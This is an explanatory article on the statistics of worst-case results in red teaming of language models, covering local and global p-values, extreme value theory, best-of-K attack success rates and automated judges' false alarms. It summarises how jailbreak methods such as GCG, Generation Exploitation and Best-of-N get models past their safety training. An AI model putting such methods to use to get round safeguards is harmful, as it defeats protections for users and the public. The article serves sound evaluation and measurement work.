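# Statistical significance of worst-case results in adversarial testing of AI models

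## What does it mean for a worst-case test result to be due to chance?

Adversarial testing, which many practitioners call red teaming, means trying to make an AI model misbehave in order to learn how it fails. A tester sends a prompt (the text a user would type) to the model being tested, called the target model, which returns a response. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a failure, or gives it a score, with higher scores for worse responses. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or a second AI model.

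A tester can summarize the results of many prompts with the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals, such as getting help with a phishing website, that the judge counts as met. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because a goal may get one attempt or hundreds. Another summary is the worst score in the whole test.

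Testers report the worst case because an average can hide a rare failure. A model that answers only one of 10,000 requests for help with a weapon has an excellent average. Attackers also search for a prompt that works and reuse it, rather than picking prompts at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) follows this reasoning in measuring risk. It uses the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment as a stand-in for the most effective jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's safety training. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a single response sampled from it shows the behaviour in question.

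The worst score in a test depends partly on chance, because any real test covers only a small sample of the possible prompts and responses. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10³⁴ would remain. The responses are usually random too, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

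### Local and global p-values

To say how much chance could explain, the tester needs a null hypothesis, which specifies how scores would be distributed if the failure in question were absent. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but readers often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

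A p-value of 1 in 1,000 is unlikely to arise by chance for a single prompt that the tester chose beforehand, but among 10,000 prompts, about ten will have p-values that low by chance alone. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem, and it requires distinguishing two p-values. The local p-value is the chance, under the null hypothesis, that one prompt fixed in advance scores at least as high as the observed value. The global p-value is the chance, under the same null, that the highest score in the whole search is at least as high as the observed value.

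Particle physicists have studied this for decades as the look-elsewhere effect, because they search for new particles by scanning a range of masses for an unexplained bump in the data. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) expresses the effect as a trial factor, the global p-value divided by the local one. The factor is never below 1, since a fluctuation somewhere in the range is at least as likely as one at a given mass. In 2012 ATLAS, one of the two experiments that found the Higgs boson, had a local p-value of 1.7 in a billion. The global p-value over the full range of masses was 1.7 in ten million, a trial factor of about 100 (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*).

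People are poor at correcting for this by eye. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from the physicist Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones drawn from a smooth curve with no bump. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

The trial factor depends on what counts as "elsewhere", and the data do not determine that. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) puts the trial factors of the Higgs searches at 20 to 30, well below 100; a narrower range of masses would explain the difference. The teams at the Large Hadron Collider knew that their choice of range was arbitrary and, as *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) recounts, gave the global p-value for two ranges. A red team must also define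 its search, which could be the prompts in one harm category or every prompt in the campaign, including batches it left out of the write-up. Grosso and colleagues call a global p-value incomplete unless the analyst states which definition applies. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes quoting only the smallest local p-value from a collection as a form of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant.

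According to the same work, a replication carries little or no look-elsewhere effect if it looks only where the first result appeared. A tester can therefore send the worst prompt again. Because this is now a single prompt fixed in advance, the local p-value of the new score is the right one. Repeating the prompt only removes luck in the sampling, though. A judge that misreads a certain kind of response will probably misread it again.

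### Which null hypothesis?

Physicists have a detailed theory of what their data look like without a new particle, but nobody has such a theory for a language model. A tester who says a result "could be chance" may mean at least three things.

The tester may mean that the target never fails and that every high score is the judge's mistake. Judges do make such mistakes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 responses from two models to eight automated judges. One judge, OpenAI's moderation classifier, flagged 34 responses from one model that the human annotator did not count as harmful. Of those, 32 contained standard refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or weapons, so the classifier had reacted to the topic. The tester has to measure each judge's error rate, which then determines the null distribution.

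A second possible meaning is that the target is no worse than a reference model, such as its predecessor, though both may fail occasionally. The null distribution then comes from running the same search on the reference model.

Or the tester may accept that failures occur and ask whether they happen more often than the developer tolerates. For example, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the security vendor APIsec's research lab, sets a null hypothesis of "acceptable risk" against an alternative of "elevated risk", each with its own failure rate.

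The choice of null can determine whether a worst-case result is attributed to chance. Suppose a small test has 100 independent prompts and a worst score of 4.0, and the three nulls have the made-up values below. The last column is the chance, under each null, that at least one of the 100 scores is 4.0 or higher.

| Null hypothesis | Chance that one prompt reaches 4.0 | Chance that the worst of 100 does |
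|---|---|---|
| Only judge errors: scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| No worse than the reference model, whose scores are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 | 0.13% | 12.6% |
| The developer tolerates one response in 1,000 at 4.0 or above | 0.1% | 9.5% |

With the usual cut-off of 5%, which Ronald Fisher proposed for convenience, the tester rejects the first null but not the other two. These results are compatible because a weakness that the reference model shares easily explains the 4.0, even though judge error explains it poorly. But if a report gives only "p = 0.003", readers must guess which null the tester rejected, and I suspect many will guess the most alarming one.

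A null can also be too narrow. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small open model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that differ in little more than the full stops after his initials. With 168,700 samples of each, the model answered yes about 87% of the time to one wording and 95% to the other, and a standard test of equality gave a p-value near zero. The difference is real, but no user would care about it. They propose a composite null, which is a set of answer rates instead of a single one. The tester lists rewordings that ought to make no difference, samples the model on each, and rejects the null only if the new prompt's rate is far from the rates for all of them. However, for a fixed number of samples per wording, each wording added to the list raises the chance that one estimate lands near the new prompt's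 rate by accident, so real differences become harder to detect.

### When chance is beside the point

Some failures can be established without a p-value. If the target writes attack code and an engineer runs it and finds that it works, then the target is capable of writing such code, no matter how many prompts the tester tried first. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming a type of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of attack success rates.

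A reproduced failure proves that the target can produce a certain harmful output, but very little else, as two of Kaur's calculations show. If the procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies by 100 the odds that the target can produce the output at all. But a single harmful output among 520 prompts multiplies by only 1.54 the odds that the target fails on one prompt in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000. Kaur warns against comparing such figures directly, since they apply to different questions.

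Responses can also be hard to verify. The annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues could judge whether a code snippet would work, but a false claim about the history of an unfamiliar country might seem plausible. When nobody can check the response, the score is the only evidence, and if it is noisy, it has to be compared with the scores that chance alone could produce.

A claim about a disposition, meaning how the target tends to behave over a population of prompts, also needs a chance level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a shift in recent evaluations towards such claims and away from isolated failures. Comparisons need a chance level too. Suppose two models are identical and their scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. If one model gets 10,000 prompts and the other gets 1,000, the first has a 10 in 11 chance of having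 the higher worst score, because it has 10,000 of the 11,000 draws.

### Failures found and failures not found

A p-value for the maximum helps assess whether an observed high score is due to chance, so it does not apply when a test finds no failure. The tester can instead give an upper limit on how often the target fails. This limit only makes sense relative to a reference distribution, which is a declared probability distribution over prompts. Kaur explains that the prompts on which the target fails may be almost absent from the test but common in deployment, so a clean result under one distribution does not limit the failure rate under another unless a further assumption links the two.

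Physicists correct for the look-elsewhere effect when they claim a discovery, but not when they rule a particle out. Grosso and colleagues cite a proof by Lockhart that the relevant trial factor is at most the number of null hypotheses that can be true at once. When physicists rule out masses, each null hypothesis is "the particle has this mass", and a particle has only one mass, so the factor is 1. This exemption does not generally apply to red teaming, because a model can fail on many kinds of request at once. A tester who claims low failure rates for 500 kinds of request together still has to correct for multiple comparisons.

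### A running example

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 prompts to a target model, once each. The prompts form 500 families, each containing 20 paraphrases of one request. The tester wrote every prompt before seeing any response, unlike in an adaptive search, where earlier responses determine what to try next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has a similar test set, with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, or 7,725 in all.

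The judge rates how much each response would help someone planning harm, which nobody can determine with confidence just by reading the response. The null hypothesis is that all the responses are equally harmless and the scores vary only because the judge is imprecise. Under this hypothesis, each score on the judge's scale follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

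The worst score is 4.0. The local p-value is 3.2 in 100,000, or about 1 in 32,000.

Physicists would call this a four-sigma result. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld surveyed the many claims of new particles that later experiments had failed to confirm. Grosso and colleagues report his estimate that each year the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps, enough for several four-sigma fluctuations from chance alone. The tester here has made a tenth as many tries, and they are not all independent, since paraphrases of one request tend to get similar responses and scores.

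The bell curve is also an assumption, and the p-value is sensitive to it. If the judge were a little noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.25, the local p-value of the same 4.0 would be about 7 in 10,000, more than twenty times as large. Even if the curve is exactly right, 1 in 32,000 is the probability for a single prompt chosen in advance, and the tester picked this one because it scored highest. The global p-value depends on how many separate chances 10,000 prompts in 500 families amount to.

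## How bad a result should chance alone produce when the tests are independent?

The simplest assumption is that all 10,000 scores are independent, meaning that no score carries information about any other. Scores for paraphrases of the same request violate this assumption, but the independent case has an exact answer, and corrections for dependence start from it.

### The distribution of the worst score

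Let F(u) be the chance, under the null hypothesis, that a single score is at most u. The worst of N scores is at most u exactly when every one of the N scores is at most u. For independent scores with the same distribution, the chance of that is the product of N equal factors:

P(worst of N scores ≤ u) = F(u)^N

Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026) derive this law in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, a set of lecture notes on the largest and smallest values in a sample. The global p-value follows in one step. If the observed worst score has local p-value p, then a single score stays below it with chance 1 − p, all N scores stay below it with chance (1 − p)^N, and at least one reaches it with chance

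global p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the running example, p is 3.17 in 100,000 and N is 10,000, so the global p-value is about 0.27. A target that gave only harmless responses would produce a worst score of 4.0 or higher in about one search in four. The trial factor is about 8,600, a little less than the number of prompts.

Under the same law, half of all such searches would have a worst score above 3.81 by chance alone, and nine in ten would have one between 3.43 and 4.41. The tester's worst score of 4.0 is therefore unremarkable.

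*The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (Hansen, 2020) shows that, for any continuous distribution, the average value of F at the maximum of N independent scores is N/(N + 1). The worst of 10,000 independent scores therefore has an average local p-value of 1 in 10,001. The tester's p-value of 1 in 32,000 is about a third of that.

The scores can come from different distributions. If the judge is noisier on some topics than on others, the tester can convert each score to a local p-value and look at the smallest. For independent continuous scores, the chance that the smallest of N local p-values is p or lower is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

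The formula does require an accurate F, because it raises F, including any error in it, to the 10,000th power. If the judge's standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1, the global p-value of the 4.0 result would be 0.999 instead of 0.27.

### The Šidák and Bonferroni corrections

A tester can also fix the global level first and work out how extreme a single score has to be. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^N equal to a chosen level α and solving for p gives

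p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

This is the Šidák correction, which the Czech statistician Zbyněk Šidák published in 1967. With α at 5% and 10,000 prompts, a prompt's local p-value must be at most 5.13 in a million, which corresponds to a score of about 4.41.

The better-known Bonferroni correction divides α by N. Here that gives a per-test threshold of 5 in a million, or a score of about 4.42. The correction relies on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. By the same rule, the global p-value for the observed score of 4.0 is at most 10,000 × 3.17/100,000, or about 0.32.

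The 0.32 is also the average number of harmless responses per search that score 4.0 or higher. It exceeds 0.27 because about 4% of searches contain two or more such responses, and the sum counts those searches more than once. The table shows how the figures change with the size of the search. Its "typical" worst score is the level that, on average, one score in N exceeds.

| Independent prompts | Typical worst score | Score needed for a global 5% level | Global p-value of a 4.0 | Union bound for a 4.0 |
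|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 3.28 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.88 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 4.41 | 27% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 4.89 | 96% | no limit (sum above 100%) |

The Šidák and Bonferroni corrections nearly agree when the global p-value is small, which is when a tester would want to claim a finding. Assuming independence therefore gains the tester little over Bonferroni, which relies on the union bound and so holds whatever the dependence between scores. The Šidák formula is too strict when scores tend to rise together, as those of paraphrases probably do, and it can be too lenient when a high score on one prompt makes high scores on others less likely. Bonferroni is the safer default, though it can also be far too strict when many prompts are near-copies.

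Both corrections make real failures harder to detect. Suppose one prompt exposes a weakness that raises its average score from 0 to 3, with the same judge noise. If the tester had chosen that prompt in advance, it would need a score of 1.64 to pass the 5% level, which it would reach 91% of the time. As one of 10,000 prompts, it needs 4.41, which it reaches about 8% of the time. Retesting the highest-scoring prompts avoids much of this loss, because the tester then corrects only for the number of prompts retested.

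### Why the worst normal score grows slowly

The required score in the table rises by only about half a point each time the search becomes ten times larger. The reason is the shape of the normal curve. Pruszczyk and Schehr estimate the typical maximum by asking at what level the expected number of higher scores is about one, so that N times the chance of exceeding it equals 1. For a standard normal score, the chance of exceeding u falls roughly like e^(−u²/2). Setting N × e^(−u²/2) equal to 1 gives

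u ≈ √(2 log N)

where log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm already grows slowly, and the square root slows it further. Raising the typical worst score by one full point, from 3.72 to 4.72, takes more than 80 times as many prompts.

This formula describes growth well but overestimates the score itself. For 10,000 prompts it gives 4.29 instead of the correct 3.72, because the derivation drops a factor of u√(2π) from the denominator of the normal tail. A tester who relied on it would think a worst score of 4.0 was unusually mild. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013) prove in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* that the square of the typical value always lies between 2 log N − log(4π log N) and 2 log N. For 10,000 prompts, the square roots of these limits are 3.70 and 4.29, so the lower limit is a much better approximation.

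Other distributions give very different worst scores. If scores followed an exponential distribution, whose tail falls like e^(−u), the typical worst score would be log N, or 9.2 for 10,000 prompts. With the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails, it would be about N/π, or 3,200, and doubling the number of prompts would double it. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be 1 − 1/N.

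### The three limit types

These examples represent the only three kinds of limiting behaviour. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett studied the problem in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved the general theorem in 1943. If we can choose a shift a and a positive scale b for each N so that the distribution of (worst score − a)/b approaches a fixed, non-trivial curve as N grows, then that curve must belong to one of three families, apart from a further shift and change of scale.

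| Type | Limiting chance that the rescaled worst score is at most y | Tail of a single score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−y)) | Falls faster than any power of the score | Normal, exponential |
| Fréchet | exp(−y^(−α)) for y > 0 | Falls like the power u^(−α) | Cauchy, with α = 1 |
| Weibull | exp(−\|y\|^α) for y < 0 | Stops at a highest value; the chance of lying within d of it falls like d^α | Uniform, with α = 1 |

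The theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. The type depends only on the upper tail of F, so two judges can have the same type of limit even if their ordinary scores look quite different.

For example, if scores are exponentially distributed, the worst of N scores has probability (1 − e^(−w))^N of being at most w. Substituting w = log N + z, where z measures the worst score relative to its typical value, log N, gives (1 − e^(−z)/N)^N. As N grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution.

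A score with a ceiling can lead to the Gumbel type instead of the Weibull type. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), a pedagogical review, gives a Gumbel limit when the density vanishes faster than any power as the score approaches its ceiling. This can easily happen with an automated judge. If the judge produces a normally distributed number and then maps it onto a scale from 0 to 1 with the usual logistic function, the limit is Gumbel.

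The type of limit depends partly on the scale on which the judge records its scores. An exponentially distributed score X has a Gumbel limit. Recording e^X instead gives a Fréchet limit, and recording 1 − e^(−X), which is uniform between 0 and 1, gives a Weibull limit. The worst prompt and its global p-value are the same on all three scales because each conversion preserves the order of the scores.

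The theorem also does not guarantee that a limit exists. Suppose a judge gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 and mistakenly gives a harmless response a 10 once in 1,000 times. The worst of 10,000 ratings is then a 10 in more than 99.99% of searches, and no shifting or scaling turns this distribution into one of the three curves. The exact law F(u)^N still applies, and it shows that a single 10 is no evidence of a harmful response.

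### Slow convergence to the Gumbel curve

For normal scores the limit exists, but the distribution of the maximum approaches it with what Fisher and Tippett called "extreme slowness". Peter Hall proved in 1979 that, even with the best choice of shift and scale, the largest gap between the true distribution of the maximum and the Gumbel curve shrinks only in proportion to 1/log N. With the shift and scale in common use, the gap shrinks slightly more slowly. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) derives the exact rate for that choice, which has an additional factor of (log log N)².

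Gasull and colleagues computed the largest error in the Gumbel approximation. With the constants Hall used, it is about 5.3 percentage points for 1,000 scores and still 1.5 points for ten billion. Gasull and colleagues' own constants reduce these errors to about 1.5 and 0.5 points. Hansen simulated ten million sets of normal scores for each of the set sizes 100 and 1,000, and the histograms of the maxima differed visibly from the Gumbel curves. His corresponding simulations for the Fréchet and Weibull types showed no such mismatch.

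In the running example, the Gumbel curve with the usual constants gives a global p-value of 28% for a worst score of 4.0, close to the exact 27%. The relative error grows at higher scores, making them look less surprising than they are. At 5.0 the curve gives 0.44% instead of 0.29%, and at 6.0 its p-value is about six times the exact value.

*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) traces nearly all the error for normal scores to the steps that fit the normal tail to the Gumbel form. An earlier step approximates the number of scores above a high level by a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. This replaces 1 − (1 − p)^N with 1 − e^(−Np) and adds an error of only order log N/N. *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems* (2020) describes a different remedy, a sequence of approximating distributions that changes with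 N and converges much faster than the fixed Gumbel curve.

A tester who knows F needs neither remedy, because F(u)^N is exact and takes one line of code. The limit types are useful when F is unknown and the tester must estimate its tail from data.

### The best of many random guessers

The same law applies when a score is a count, such as the number of questions a model answers correctly. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) uses it to correct a common practice in measuring the accuracy of language models. In-context learning means giving a model a few worked examples in its prompt instead of training it further. Accuracy varies a great deal with the choice of examples, so researchers try many prompts on the same questions and report the best accuracy. They then compare it with the average accuracy of one random guesser, which is 50% when each question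 has two possible answers.

Yauney and Mimno argue that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers. Suppose there are n questions and each guess is right with probability p. The number of correct guesses by one guesser has a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the chance that it is at most k. The best of t independent guessers gets exactly k right when all of them get at most k right but not all get at most k − 1, so

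P(best = k) = F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t

Multiplying each possible accuracy k/n by this chance and adding up gives the expected best accuracy:

expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ k [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 0 to n

With 100 two-way questions and only ten guessers, the result is 0.575, well above 0.5. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same figure, because each guesser's accuracy varies less.

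They tested the effect on six language models with about seven billion parameters each, which they compressed to 4-bit precision to make the tasks harder. The models answered questions from 16 multiple-choice tasks, with at most 200 questions per task. For each model and task, they compared up to 200 prompts containing one worked example, and repeated this with two and four examples, for a total of 288 experiments. The best prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 experiments. In 56 of these (22%), it scored below the expected best score of the random guessers.

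All 56 cases came from eight of the 16 tasks, and two of those, recognizing formal fallacies and identifying languages, accounted for 24. The 22% is therefore specific to small models of 2023 and 2024 on tasks that were hard for them. When Yauney and Mimno applied the baseline to published results from two other groups, 3.3% and 6.0% of the results fell below it in two sets of experiments with ten prompts each, and 9.8% did in one with 320 prompts. They attribute the low shares in the ten-prompt experiments to strong models and few prompts.

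Passing the stronger baseline is still weak evidence. Because that baseline is an average, the best of t guessers will exceed it in roughly half of all attempts. A significance test requires the global p-value, which is 1 − F(k − 1)^t for a best count of k. Yauney and Mimno also give this formula. It assumes that the guessers are independent, but prompts for one model on one set of questions usually are not, and Yauney and Mimno name this dependence as an obstacle to a rigorous test.

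They also checked whether the stronger baseline predicts performance on new questions. They randomly split each task's questions 100 times, each time choosing the best prompt on three quarters of the questions and testing it on the rest. The chosen prompt beat chance on the new questions 73% of the time. The usual baseline correctly predicted whether it would do so in 82% of cases, and the stronger baseline in 79%. But the stronger baseline had a higher area under the ROC curve, 0.80 compared with 0.67. For a yes-or-no prediction, this area is the average of the success rates on true and on false cases.

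Those figures imply that the usual baseline accepted almost every prompt that would go on to beat chance, but rejected only about a third of those that would not. The stronger baseline rejected about four fifths of the prompts that would not beat chance, but also about a fifth of those that would. Which baseline is preferable depends on whether a false claim or a missed success is worse. When the full distributions were used instead of a single cut-off, the two baselines performed identically. This is because F^t rises whenever F does, so correcting for the number of guessers moves the threshold without changing the ranking of results.

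The same arithmetic applies when a red team selects for the worst behaviour instead of the best accuracy. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently of one another, and a tester applies ten attack methods to the same 100 attack goals. If the target never responds harmfully, a method chosen in advance has a 2.8% chance of showing an attack success rate of 10% or more. The chance that at least one of the ten methods shows such a rate is 25%, and with 50 methods it is 76%.

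A reader can make this correction only if the tester states how many methods were compared. Researchers often leave such numbers out. In a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that said they reported the best accuracy over several prompts. Only one of the three stated how many times the researchers had used the validation set, the questions on which they chose their prompt.

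## What success rate should chance produce when every attack gets many attempts?

Testers often make many attempts at each attack goal and count the goal as met if the judge flags at least one response. If a flagged response scores 1 and any other scores 0, the result for a goal is the highest score among its K attempts, and the attack success rate is the average of these maxima over all goals. Like the worst score, this rate tends to rise with K.

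In the running example, suppose the tester counts any response that scores above 2.33 as harmful. Under the null hypothesis that every response is harmless, the judge then wrongly flags 1% of responses. If the tester sends one paraphrase of each of the 500 requests, about 5 requests will seem to succeed. If the tester sends all 20 paraphrases and the judge's errors are independent, about 91 requests will seem to succeed, an attack success rate of 18% even though every response is harmless. To reject the null at the 5% level, the tester would then need about 106 apparent successes, or 21%.

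### Judge errors over one attempt and over many

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a single attempt. Let α now stand for the true probability that one attempt at a randomly chosen goal succeeds. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Then

expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

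In their example, two targets both have α = 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's responses correctly, but the expected success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first target's failures and flags 16% of its harmless responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The success rates are therefore not comparable, even though the targets are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

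With many attempts, it is easiest to start with one goal. Let a be the probability that a single attempt at this goal really succeeds, so that the judge flags an attempt with probability r = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a). If the K attempts are independent,

chance of at least one flagged response = 1 − (1 − r)^K

The expected success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − r)^K over the goals. If the target never fails, a is 0 for every goal and r is the false-positive rate (FPR), so the chance level is the average of 1 − (1 − FPR)^K.

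In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) also point out that with what they call many-trial attacks, each extra response gives the judge another chance to mistake a failed attack for a success. They want researchers to account for the judge's false-positive rate when assessing the significance of such results.

### The average false-positive rate does not fix the chance level

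Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses on average, and each goal gets 392 attempts, as in one published experiment. If the errors are independent and equally likely for every goal, the chance of at least one false success for each goal is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. If the judge instead misreads every harmless response to 1% of the goals and none to the rest, the success rate expected by chance stays at 1% however many attempts each goal gets.

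Many cases with the same average false-positive rate of 1% fall in between. If half of the goals have a rate of 2% and the other half have none, the chance level is 50%. If a tenth of the goals have a rate of 10% and the rest have none, the chance level is 10%.

If attempts at the same goal are independent given that goal's false-positive rate, the chance success rate must lie between the two extremes. It cannot fall below the average false-positive rate, because the first attempt alone produces that many false successes. It cannot exceed 1 − (1 − FPR)^K, with FPR set to the average rate, because this curve flattens as FPR rises, so differences in rates between goals can only lower the average. For 392 attempts and an average rate of 1%, the limits are 1% and 98%, which are too far apart to be of much use.

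A tester who checks one harmless response per goal can estimate the judge's average error rate, but needs several per goal to see whether the errors are concentrated on a few goals or spread across all of them.

Real judges probably make both kinds of error. The moderation classifier that Wan and colleagues tested flagged plain refusals of requests about bombs, and would presumably do so again on the next attempt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found signs of persistent errors when it compared four automated judges with human labellers on 6,642 responses that four open models gave to 100 harmful requests under five attacks. The judges' accuracy varied considerably from one request to another, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Three of the judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but were right on only 17% to 30% of the responses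 that all the other judges had misread. This suggests that certain responses mislead most judges, in which case a vote among judges would not remove the error.

### A best-of-392 rate against a one-attempt rate

The 392 attempts come from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that keeps the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly the target picks each token. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of text to append to the request. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

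The GCG test refined the added text over 500 steps and then sampled one response to the final version. The Generation Exploitation test sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge evaluated only that one. The Generation Exploitation success rate therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the GCG rate estimates how often a single response does.

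Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A request with a real success probability of 1% per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The same calculation applies to judge errors, so a high best-of-392 rate can come from rare real failures, rare judge errors or both. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, each using a different one of the 500 strings it generates along the way.

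They then reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They used the same 100 requests and two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and sampled 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. They also added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0, which make unlikely tokens more probable.

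On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 at every setting except the highest temperatures, whereas Huang and colleagues had claimed that it depended strongly on the setting. The best-of-49 rate did climb as the settings became more random, because of how success is spread over requests. At low temperatures, some requests succeed often and many practically never do. At higher temperatures, the success probability falls for many requests but rises from practically zero to slightly above it for others. The average hardly changes, but many more requests succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

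Two hypothetical extremes, both with a one-attempt success rate of 20%, show how large this effect can be. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the best-of-49 rate is also 20%. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the best-of-49 rate is over 99.99%. Some forecasts for larger numbers of attempts use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to describe how the chance of success varies between requests.

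Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that random settings raise the reported rate mainly when combined with many attempts. The smaller model supports this less clearly, because its one-attempt rate rose more noticeably with temperature. This part of their argument also leaves out judge error. Huang and colleagues' classifier decided which responses in the rerun counted as successes, so the success rates of some requests may have risen slightly above zero because it misread stranger text. Huang and colleagues had already found that it flagged responses made up entirely of placeholder or end-of-text tokens, and had filtered those out.

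### Plain repeated sampling as a baseline

Even if the judge made no errors, a tester would still need to test a second null hypothesis, that the attack works no better than asking the same question many times. The tester can measure the success rate expected under this hypothesis directly by sending the unmodified request K times.

Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models with about 50 attempts per goal, but their baseline gave each unmodified request only one attempt. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one of the safest in the comparison, the baseline success rate was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request at temperature 2.0 and got 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6.

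They did not use the same judge as Chu and colleagues, so they say the two figures are not directly comparable, although they expect the judges to agree on most responses. If the 160 requests are a random sample of possible requests, sampling error also gives the measured rate of 0.83 a 95% margin of about six points either way, which is more than the gap to 0.88. The experiment therefore shows that most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over the one-attempt baseline could come from the extra attempts, but it does not show that the jailbreak is useless.

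Many of the 160 requests are also not really harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, arguably violate it for seven and clearly not violate it for two. So neither 0.83 nor 0.88 measures how often a model behaves dangerously.

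They recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak show that the jailbreak beats repeated sampling with the same K. As a harder test, they suggest comparing it with Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly changes the request before each attempt. This takes little compute and often finds responses that exact repetition misses.

Under deterministic decoding, the target always picks its most probable token, so all K attempts should give the same response and repeating the attack should not improve its chance of success. In practice, Chouldechova and colleagues occasionally got slightly different responses under a setting that should have been deterministic, possibly because of low numerical precision and splitting the model across several processors.

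### How often judges raise false alarms

Two comparisons of judges, both from autumn 2026, can be used to estimate the judge-error null. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave three small language models the same instruction to answer yes or no on whether a response complied with the request. They also tested a rule that counts a response as a success unless it starts with a standard refusal phrase. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six published judges, running five of them on the same underlying model. These included JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, and the JailbreakBench judge, which asks a model for a single overall verdict.

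The table gives results on three sets of human-labelled responses. Some of the rates are calculated from the papers' error counts or from their accuracy, precision and F1 scores. The last two columns assume that errors are independent and equally likely for every goal, so their values are upper limits.

| Judge | Labelled set | Harmless responses flagged | Real failures flagged | Chance level, 50 attempts | Chance level, 392 attempts |
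|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, Qwen 3.5 9B | StrongREJECT | 0.6% | 3% | 27% | 91% |
| Yes/no, Ministral 3 8B | StrongREJECT | 0.7% | 7% | 30% | 94% |
| Yes/no, Gemma 4 12B | StrongREJECT | 9.8% | 56% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Refusal phrases | StrongREJECT | 67% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| JADES | JailbreakQR | 5.8% | 91% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| JADES | JailMeter-Eva | 3.9% | 92% | 86% | over 99.9% |
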